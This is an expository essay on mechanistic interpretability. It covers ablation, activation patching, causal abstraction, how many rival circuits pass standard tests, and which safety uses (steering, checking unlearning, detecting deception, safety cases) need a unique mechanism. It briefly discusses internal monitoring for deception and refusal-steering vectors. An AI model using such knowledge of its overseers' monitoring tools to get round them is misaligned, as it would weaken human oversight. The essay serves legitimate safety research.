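# Which safety uses of interpretability need a unique mechanism, and which need only control

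## What an explanation of a model is, and what would make it unique

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by studying the computations inside them. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern these operations, called parameters, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Anyone who has the parameters can write out every operation the network performs on a given input. In that sense, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a model. But a full list of operations can include billions of multiplications, and nobody can learn from it why a model refused one request and granted another. Interpretability researchers look for a shorter account that people can follow and that still matches what the network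 does.

### Looking inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output, such as the several thousand numbers for the word "Paris" after the tenth layer. A *component* is a part of the network that carries out one step. The main components of a transformer are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each token separately.

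Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the activations after a given layer as the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all components up to that layer, leaving normalisation aside. A researcher can therefore replace one component's term and let the rest of the computation run from there.

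A single number in these lists seldom has a single meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *directions*. A direction φ is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the activations h, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the matching concept is present. For a refusal direction, φ·h would be large on requests that the model is about to decline. Researchers can also add a multiple of φ to the activations while the model runs to shift its behaviour, and φ is then called a *steering vector*. Not every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and note that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures in the model involved in refusal.

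A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. For example, a logistic regression can take the activations at the end of a sentence and return the probability that the sentence is true. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

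To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene. Consider the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". *Ablation* knocks out a component by overwriting its output with a value that carries no information about this particular prompt. There are three common versions:

- Zero ablation writes in zeros. An attention head that would have added a list of numbers to the running total now adds nothing.
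- Mean ablation writes in the component's average output over many prompts. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) the average covers 20,000 samples, with a separate average for each position in the text.
- Resample ablation writes in the output that the component had on another prompt drawn at random, perhaps one about the weather.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. There is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A large drop in performance after zero ablation may mean that the component mattered, or only that later components received values they never receive when the model runs normally.

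*Activation patching* overwrites an internal value with the value it takes on another input, to see how the output changes. Resample ablation does the same, but in activation patching the researcher usually picks the other input so that it differs in one respect. Here the other input is "Mary and John went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to". Let M be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the next word. The effect of a component is M on the normal run minus M on the patched run. If patching one head changes M from 3 to −1, that head has an effect of 4 and evidently carries information about who is giving the drink.

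A *circuit* is a part of a network's graph of components and connections that still reproduces a given behaviour after a researcher removes or overwrites the rest. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the tokens A B C A B, many language models predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, an attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position whose record shows B. That position holds C, so the head raises the prediction of C.

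*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit's outputs match those of the whole model. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For language models, researchers often compare the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to the next token. Full agreement is rare in large models. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

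### An algorithm and its location

In interpretability, an *explanation* is a simplified account of how a model produces a behaviour. It states which algorithm the model runs and where in the network each step happens, whereas a circuit on its own only lists parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that recognises rectangles. The algorithm might be to detect edges, detect right angles, then check that there are four right angles. The explanation assigns each of these steps to particular neurons and gives a rule for translating their activations into the algorithm's terms, such as "above 0.5 means that a right angle is present". For the translation to be consistent, running the network one step and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm one step.

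Researchers reach explanations by two routes, which Méloux and colleagues name "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In the where-then-what approach, the researcher first finds a circuit and then interprets it. One automated procedure starts at the model's output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. The researcher then works out what each part of the circuit does, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate it most. This step relies on human judgement and is hardest when one neuron represents several concepts.

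In the what-then-where approach, the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, then searches the network for places that behave like the algorithm's variables. This test is stricter because the researcher knows in advance what each intervention should do. But it can only confirm algorithms that somebody has thought of, and researchers have no systematic way to choose candidates.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal values

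The theory behind the what-then-where route is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to one of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change inside the network that has the same effect on the result.

Geiger and colleagues explain the test with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, holds the partial sum at some location L, and then adds z. The test runs as follows:

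1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The partial sum is 3 and the result is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). The partial sum is 9.
3. Go back to (1, 2, 3) and put 9 in place of the partial sum. The algorithm now returns 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the activations at L with those that arise at L on (4, 5, 6), and read the output.

An output of 12 matches the prediction. An output of 6 would mean that the swap at L made no difference, so L cannot hold a partial sum that the network later uses. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that is supposed to hold z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

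A real network's output rarely matches the proposed algorithm's prediction after every swap of internal values, so researchers report the share of swaps after which it does. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy, or *interchange accuracy* for short.

The score depends on how one divides up the activations. A small example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns "true" only if both are 1. Inside it are two hidden values, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

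h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network returns "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1). The proposed algorithm now has two 1s and returns "true". But the network returns "false", because h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94 add up to only 1.54.

That is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of h₁, so the proposal has an interchange accuracy of 15/16, or about 94%, but it is wrong as an exact claim about the network. If the researcher undoes the rotation before swapping and restores it afterwards, all 16 swaps match, which shows that the algorithm was right but the proposed location was wrong. Geiger and colleagues built distributed alignment search, a method that finds such rotations by gradient descent. On a network trained to judge whether two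 pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), it found an alignment with 100% interchange accuracy.

### What "unique" means

*Identifiability* is the precise statistical form of the idea that evidence might single out one explanation. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, developed a general theory of it for models with finitely many parameters. Two settings of the parameters are observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution, so that no amount of data can distinguish them. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent.

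They also define a function of the parameters as identifiable if it takes the same value in all equivalent structures. Suppose the data follow y = (a + b)x. The settings a = 1, b = 4 and a = 2, b = 3 fit equally well, so the data identify the sum a + b, which is 5 in both cases, but not a or b individually.

Méloux and colleagues brought the term to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. Two explanations are rivals only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or its location. A coarse account and a detailed account of the same computation are not rivals, since both can be true. Nor are explanations that differ only trivially, such as by swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout. There is a *unique mechanism* when only one explanation passes the tests set for it,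 ignoring differences that do not matter for the use.

A more general definition appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). There an interpretability task has three ingredients: a distribution of questions q about the network, a set of admissible explanations e, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation is its average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

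and the task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest risk, again up to differences accepted in advance. Interchange accuracy fits this scheme. The questions are swaps, D is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, and the accuracy is 1 − L(e). On this definition, uniqueness belongs to the tests as much as to the network. Asking the same questions on more data will not break a true tie between two explanations, whereas a new kind of intervention might.

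Ties between explanations are common in practice. Méloux and colleagues found them throughout the small networks they searched exhaustively, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pre-trained language models, too, a group of neurons sufficient for a behaviour need not be the only one.

### Predicting outputs, predicting interventions, and being the only account

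An explanation of a model can have three merits that are easy to confuse. It may predict what the model outputs, it may predict how the output changes when someone changes the model's internals, and it may be the only explanation that does so.

Two explanations of the adding network, "add x and y, then add z" and "add y and z, then add x", predict the same output for every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. Swapping partial sums between inputs can, but only for some pairs of inputs. Replacing the partial sum for (1, 2, 3) with the one from (4, 5, 6) should give 9 + 3 = 12 under the first explanation and 1 + 11 = 12 under the second. If the replacement comes from (4, 5, 9) instead, the first predicts 12 and the second 15. An *intervention-sufficient explanation* is one that keeps passing such tests, which makes it good enough to predict what happens when the parts it names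 are changed. A rival that names different parts might pass them too, so to establish a unique mechanism, the researcher has to look for rivals and eliminate them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might also produce refusal. The paper calls what the intervention found a "control handle". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers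 and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, which they attributed largely to the field's unsettled vocabulary.

A handle is all that *control* requires, if control means the ability to change a model's behaviour in an intended way by intervening on its internals. (The phrase "AI control" usually refers to something else, namely protocols for containing an untrusted model.)

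### Five safety uses

Safety researchers want explanations for at least five jobs.

- **Steering.** A developer changes a model's activations while it runs, for example to make it refuse more harmful requests.
- **Checking removal.** An auditor establishes that a model trained to forget something, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, no longer holds that knowledge in recoverable form.
- **Detecting anomalies.** An operator monitors a model's internals for signs of deception, or for an ordinary-looking output that the model has produced for an unusual reason.
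- **Supporting a safety case.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and a developer might cite an explanation as part of that evidence.
- **Grounding trust.** A user or a regulator relies on an explanation when deciding how far to depend on the model.

Researchers disagree about how much the uniqueness of an explanation matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic stance, which holds that having several valid explanations does no harm if each serves its practical purpose. They point to a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics warned that its interventions can activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents how the model normally works. Its defenders replied that the explanation still let them predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both sides could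 be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, because steering vectors and probes that work in the laboratory often fail on new kinds of input. They think a developer who does not know which assumptions single out an explanation cannot predict when it will stop working. This is a serious objection to relying on a steering vector or probe in untested conditions, but it is weaker where the developer can test the tool in the conditions of use and withdraw it if it fails. How much an explanation has to establish therefore depends on its use, and the question for each of the five uses is whether it needs the unique mechanism or whether any intervention-sufficient explanation will do.

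## How many different explanations pass the standard tests

A large model has too many candidate explanations to check them all, so nobody knows how many would pass tests such as faithfulness and interchange accuracy. Méloux and colleagues used a computer to check every candidate in networks of a few neurons, and their counts are the clearest evidence of how far from unique a passing explanation can be.

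### Counting every explanation of a small network

Their example network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, with only 18 connections in total. Different algorithms can compute even a function this simple. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "first input 1, second input 0", then for the reverse, and returns 1 if either holds.

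Following the where-then-what route, Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and running the rest on the XOR data. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

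For the what-then-where route, they tested only two algorithms, although they counted 56 formulas of suitable depth that compute XOR. They tried placing each algorithm's intermediate steps on every possible set of neurons and found 159 placements with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who tested either algorithm alone would therefore have found perfect support for it.

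Many of these explanations differ only slightly. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms. The tie between the two algorithms is more serious, because the network would compute different things on the way to its answer under each one. Such a tie can arise because an algorithm has few tests to pass. Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 give only four cases, and so only 16 possible swaps of any one internal value.

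The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Over that range, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one reading of exactly one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. The counts for the first route are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

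They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search in full, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to any of these circuits, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interchange accuracy has a further weakness. The score depends on the function that converts activations into new coordinates before a swap, which is called an *alignment map*. The rotations that distributed alignment search finds are linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any invertible map, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs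 the task, with no errors at all. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own.
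- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random parameters. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves its own trace in the activations, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs involved from the swapped activations, then returns activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then runs in the map instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

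The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so they also tried to find one by training. They used the task from the "Mary and John" prompt, called indirect object identification, and a candidate algorithm that checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. Their map was an invertible neural network, and they applied it to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On models with random parameters, the interchange accuracy was 100% at every size. These models could not do the task, so the score must have come from the map.

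Restricting the map to linear functions restores much of the test's value. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which first appeared around training step 3,000. The most complex non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout training, even at the start. The linear maps' results also depended on the layer tested. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, their scores fell sharply at the third layer, while non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer.

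However, the restriction to linear maps is only justified if networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for their own task but admit they cannot give a formal reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps imitate the variable the researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are a more cautious choice, but they fail on tasks that need a more flexible map.

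New test cases give a better check. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with entirely different names, and interchange accuracy was low. An algorithm that chooses by word order should work for any names, so the map had evidently learned something about the names it was trained on.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

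The XOR network is tiny and a randomly initialised model is useless, so trained language models might not have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their method uses gradient descent to choose which connections, or *edges*, to keep. After finding one circuit, they run the method again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

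For indirect object identification, the first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random selections of these sizes from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. On eight other sets of prompts, the paired circuits scored between 91% and 100% and shared between 5% and 11% of their edges.

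The penalty is not the main reason for the low overlap. Chen and colleagues also ran the search without the penalty 20 times, from different random starting points. The average accuracy was 99.95%, but only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in every circuit.

Their theoretical explanation is that the contributions of different edges roughly add up. If four edges contribute 5, 4, 2 and 1 to the model's preference for the right name, then selecting the edges that contribute 5 and 1 has the same effect as selecting those that contribute 4 and 2. With tens of thousands of edges, a great many selections have nearly the same total. The totals don't need to match exactly, because the model's choice changes only if the total falls below a threshold.

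The two circuits may not be independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. But the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit could produce the answer independently, the model should have kept much of its ability. Perhaps the 96 edges the circuits share have a disproportionately large effect on the answer, or perhaps the edges outside both circuits interfere once the first circuit is gone.

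Chen and colleagues looked for a shared core. Starting from 11 edges that 20 circuits had in common, they found three edges that together pick the right name 86.7% of the time. The three form a single path from the input, through the first multilayer perceptron and one late attention head, to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched on each half, they found small, accurate circuits without the three edges. Whether the core is necessary therefore depends on how the task is defined.

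Earlier work on the same task in GPT-2 found backup heads, which are attention heads that do little until someone ablates the main ones and then take over much of their job. Other researchers have described a similar *hydra effect*, in which a later component compensates for the loss of an important head or layer. Testing components one at a time can therefore be misleading, since ablating a component that matters may change almost nothing.

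Chen and colleagues say their circuits are not backups, because all of them are active when the model runs normally. This seems to go beyond the evidence. Each circuit was scored with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, which shows that the circuit can do the task in those conditions, but not how much the intact model relies on it.

Explanations vary between models as well as within them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, and in five models with the same architecture that differ from each other only in random seed. Models with the same accuracy had different circuits, so an explanation of one model may not hold for a retrained copy.

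### Which neurons matter depends on the ablation

Ömer Tekin Yavuz worked with smaller units in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. In his first study, a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons matter by the usual standard.

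He then gave the same 12 neurons the values they take on other questions about capitals, and the preference barely changed, because these neurons have nearly the same activations on every question. Setting them to zero removes a constant signal that the model needs, but the signal contains no detectable information about Paris or any other answer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from zero ablation that the neurons encode the capital, or from resampling that they do nothing.

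The second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz overwrote the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the models then tended to answer "Simba". This worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, across three model families. Fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

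In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference was weak, but only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. The pattern is plausible because a weak preference is easier to overturn, so more subsets can do it. But Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, and he tested at most 11 questions per model, so the pattern is promising but unconfirmed. If it holds, how unique a group of neurons looks depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

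### Different circuits that run the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a language model often has one way to do a task, rather than hundreds, and that the search for circuits describes it differently each time. (Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) They studied the copying that induction circuits perform, with other words between a sequence and its repetition. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran three searches for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

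The circuits for different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their edges, using Chen and colleagues' counting method. This could mean that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one of them, such as those specific to rare words. They then measured how much accuracy improved on rare words and on everything else. The *transfer efficiency* is the improvement on everything else as a percentage of the improvement on rare words. It would be close to zero if the extra edges helped only with rare words, and 100% if they helped equally with everything.

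| Pythia model (parameters) | Edges shared by circuits for different word bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 76% | 81% |
| 160 million | 56% | 93% |
| 410 million | 43% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 37% | 97% |

The circuits look most different in the largest model, but their distinctive edges are also most interchangeable there. The circuits were also similar in other tests. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The edges common to all five included most of the attention heads that make up the induction circuit. In the same four models, the researchers also swapped internal states between prompts with rare words and those with common words. The output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often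 as when they swapped states within a band.

Much of the variation comes from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band, though the resulting circuits did equally well on each other's test data. The search algorithm tests edges one at a time, so if either of two edges is enough, it deletes the one it reaches first, which makes the other necessary. Chen and colleagues also got different circuits when they changed only the order in which this algorithm visits the attention heads within each layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them.

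To check whether these tests could find a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required answering from a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed by direct ablation that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on multilayer perceptrons. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms, at least in a network built to have them.

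This only partly answers Chen and colleagues. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* share at least a third of their edges on average, far more than 4%, so the study does not show what is happening in the more extreme pairs. It also covers only one model family and one kind of variation in the inputs, although a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had similar results. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits, which came from different but defensible choices of analysis, were not interchangeable in a functional test.

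Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat several mechanisms as one because they appear in a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and then leave the model to name the contents of one box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms are clearly different. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and a researcher could not tell from those scores that it was two circuits.

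The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

### Differences of wiring and differences of algorithm

Rival explanations can differ in wiring or in algorithm, and the evidence for the two is not equally strong.

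In trained language models, nearly all the evidence concerns which parts of the model a circuit includes. Chen and colleagues compared lists of edges and how well the circuits performed, but not the circuits' intermediate steps. Yavuz compared sets of neurons. Two circuits with few edges in common might still compute the same steps, such as finding the repeated name and then choosing the other one. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits can differ: the search is unstable, several small circuits do the same job, or the model really has several independent routes to the answer. They think their results support the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate whole circuits in combination and check whether the model still works as long as one remains.

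The best evidence that different algorithms can tie comes from the XOR network, where both algorithms may be fair descriptions of everything that the swaps can detect. The algorithms that Sutter and colleagues aligned with random networks are a different problem. They get full marks on the test despite being wrong about what the networks do, and a better test can reject them.

Some ties of this second kind may be impossible to break. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. When a tie between two algorithms can be broken, researchers can do so by finding an intervention for which the algorithms predict different outputs. For two circuits, the first step is to test each on inputs that were not used to find it. If either circuit fails, that is good evidence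 that the two differ in more than their wiring.

### What reduces the number of candidates

Training a network on more tasks can reduce the number of explanations that pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off, perhaps because networks that compute more gates have fewer spare neurons. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, another study of small networks, also found that task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks settled into one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Wider layers led to more equivalent circuits. Language models learn a huge number of tasks but are also very wide, so it is hard to know which effect is stronger. The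 results for GPT-2 suggest that breadth of training alone isn't enough to produce a unique explanation.

Preferring the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports only a weak relationship between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparse networks.

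Stricter tests make the circuits that pass them more alike. Chen and colleagues used one search method to look for circuits that either got the right answer or matched the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. For indirect object identification, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the aim was the right answer and 34% when it was to match the probabilities. For a task about completing descriptions of computer code, the overlap rose from 11% to 34%. However, the circuits also became larger, growing from an average of 320 to 499 edges on the first task and from 1,749 to 3,428 on the second, where accuracy also fell from almost 100% to 88%.

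Test results also depend on which connections researchers leave active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all conditions scored 85 percentage points higher under the more lenient test. Such a test will pass many circuits that would fail with only their selected connections. Yavuz's second ablation, which uses values from other questions of the same type, is the equivalent precaution for groups of neurons.

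Testing on new inputs rules out explanations that only fit the cases used to find them, as the unfamiliar names did for the non-linear maps. When one circuit may contain several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check them by testing every circuit on the other groups.

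The simplest precaution is to repeat the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most runs select. In their experiments, combining runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But repeating the search takes a lot of computation. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, for one simple task in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

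## How to decide whether a use needs a unique explanation

Stricter tests and repeated searches reduce the number of rival explanations, but they rarely leave only one, and they take a lot of computation. Someone who has to steer a model or vouch for its safety therefore needs to know whether the remaining rivals matter for that task. They don't matter if every explanation that passes the tests leads to the same decision.

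### The procedure

1. Write down the exact claim that the use relies on.
2. Collect the explanations that pass the tests.
3. Check whether they all give the same verdict on the claim.

Let q(E) be the verdict, such as "yes" or "no", that follows from a passing explanation E. The use requires q(E) to be constant across all passing explanations. This is weaker than requiring a unique explanation, because q(E) can be constant even when thousands of explanations pass.

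The rule is a new synthesis, not an established standard, but it has close precedents. Economists call a function of parameters identifiable if the data determine its value, even when they don't determine the individual parameters. Joshi and colleagues apply a similar idea to interpretability. They start with the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. They then group hypotheses about the model into *equivalence classes*, so that no available experiment can distinguish two members of the same class. They call an estimand identifiable if it is constant within each class and differs between classes. The rule for uses keeps only the first condition, because a developer who needs a yes-or-no answer doesn't mind if two quite different explanations both lead to "yes".

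A constant verdict is enough if the tests are sound, meaning that the correct explanation passes them. The correct explanation is then among those that pass, so if they all give the same verdict, that verdict is right even though nobody knows which explanation is correct. If they disagree, the evidence does not settle the claim, and a researcher who reports one of the verdicts is guessing. The argument can fail if a badly chosen test, such as an ablation with an unsuitable replacement value, rejects the correct explanation, or if the search misses an explanation that would have given the opposite verdict.

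The first step is to state the claim precisely enough to check. "We have found the refusal mechanism" is too vague. "Adding this vector at layer 12 raises the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 20 percentage points" specifies the intervention, the measure and the size of the effect. The claim should also specify the inputs, because a claim about the prompts in a test set is weaker than a claim about whatever users will type. When the verdict is a number, rival explanations only have to agree on it within the margin that the use allows. For example, two explanations that predict increases of 22 and 35 points agree that the increase is at least 20.

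Nobody can complete the second step for a large model, because there are too many candidate explanations. But if the claim is precise, the researcher can look for a single explanation that passes the tests and contradicts the claim, instead of listing every explanation that passes. If the researcher finds one, the claim does not follow from the tests. A failed search is evidence for the claim, and the evidence is stronger if the search was thorough. To search more thoroughly, the researcher can repeat the search from different random starting points, penalise overlap with circuits already found, and ask a colleague who doubts the claim to propose rival explanations.

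If the verdicts differ, the researcher can add an experiment that distinguishes the rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. If no such experiment is available, the researcher can only give up the use or narrow the claim until every rival explanation leads to the same verdict.

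### Four kinds of claim

The claims behind the safety uses of interpretability fall into four kinds:

- *Effect claims*: an intervention has an effect.
- *Exclusion claims*: nothing else can produce the behaviour.
- *Normality claims*: this case arose in the usual way.
- *Reason claims*: this was the reason.

A tiny network is enough to show how they differ. Its input x is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, a and b, which both copy x. Its output is

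y = a/2 + b/2

and the network *fires* when y exceeds 0.25. When x = 0, both units are 0, y is 0 and the network does not fire. When x = 1, both units are 1, y is 1 and it fires.

Suppose a researcher tests circuits in this network by setting everything outside the circuit to zero. With b at zero, y is 0.5 when x = 1 and 0 when x = 0, so a alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. So does b alone, and so do a and b together. That leaves three accounts of when the network fires: "a-only" (when a is 1), "b-only" (when b is 1) and "either" (when at least one of them is 1).

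| Claim | a-only | b-only | either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to a makes the network fire at x = 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing except a can make it fire | yes | no | no |
| Firing with a = 1 and b = 0 is normal | yes | no | unclear |
| At x = 1, it fired because a was 1 | yes | no | not because of a alone |

The three accounts differ on every row, although all of them scored perfectly on the same test. How a user should handle these differences depends on the kind of claim.

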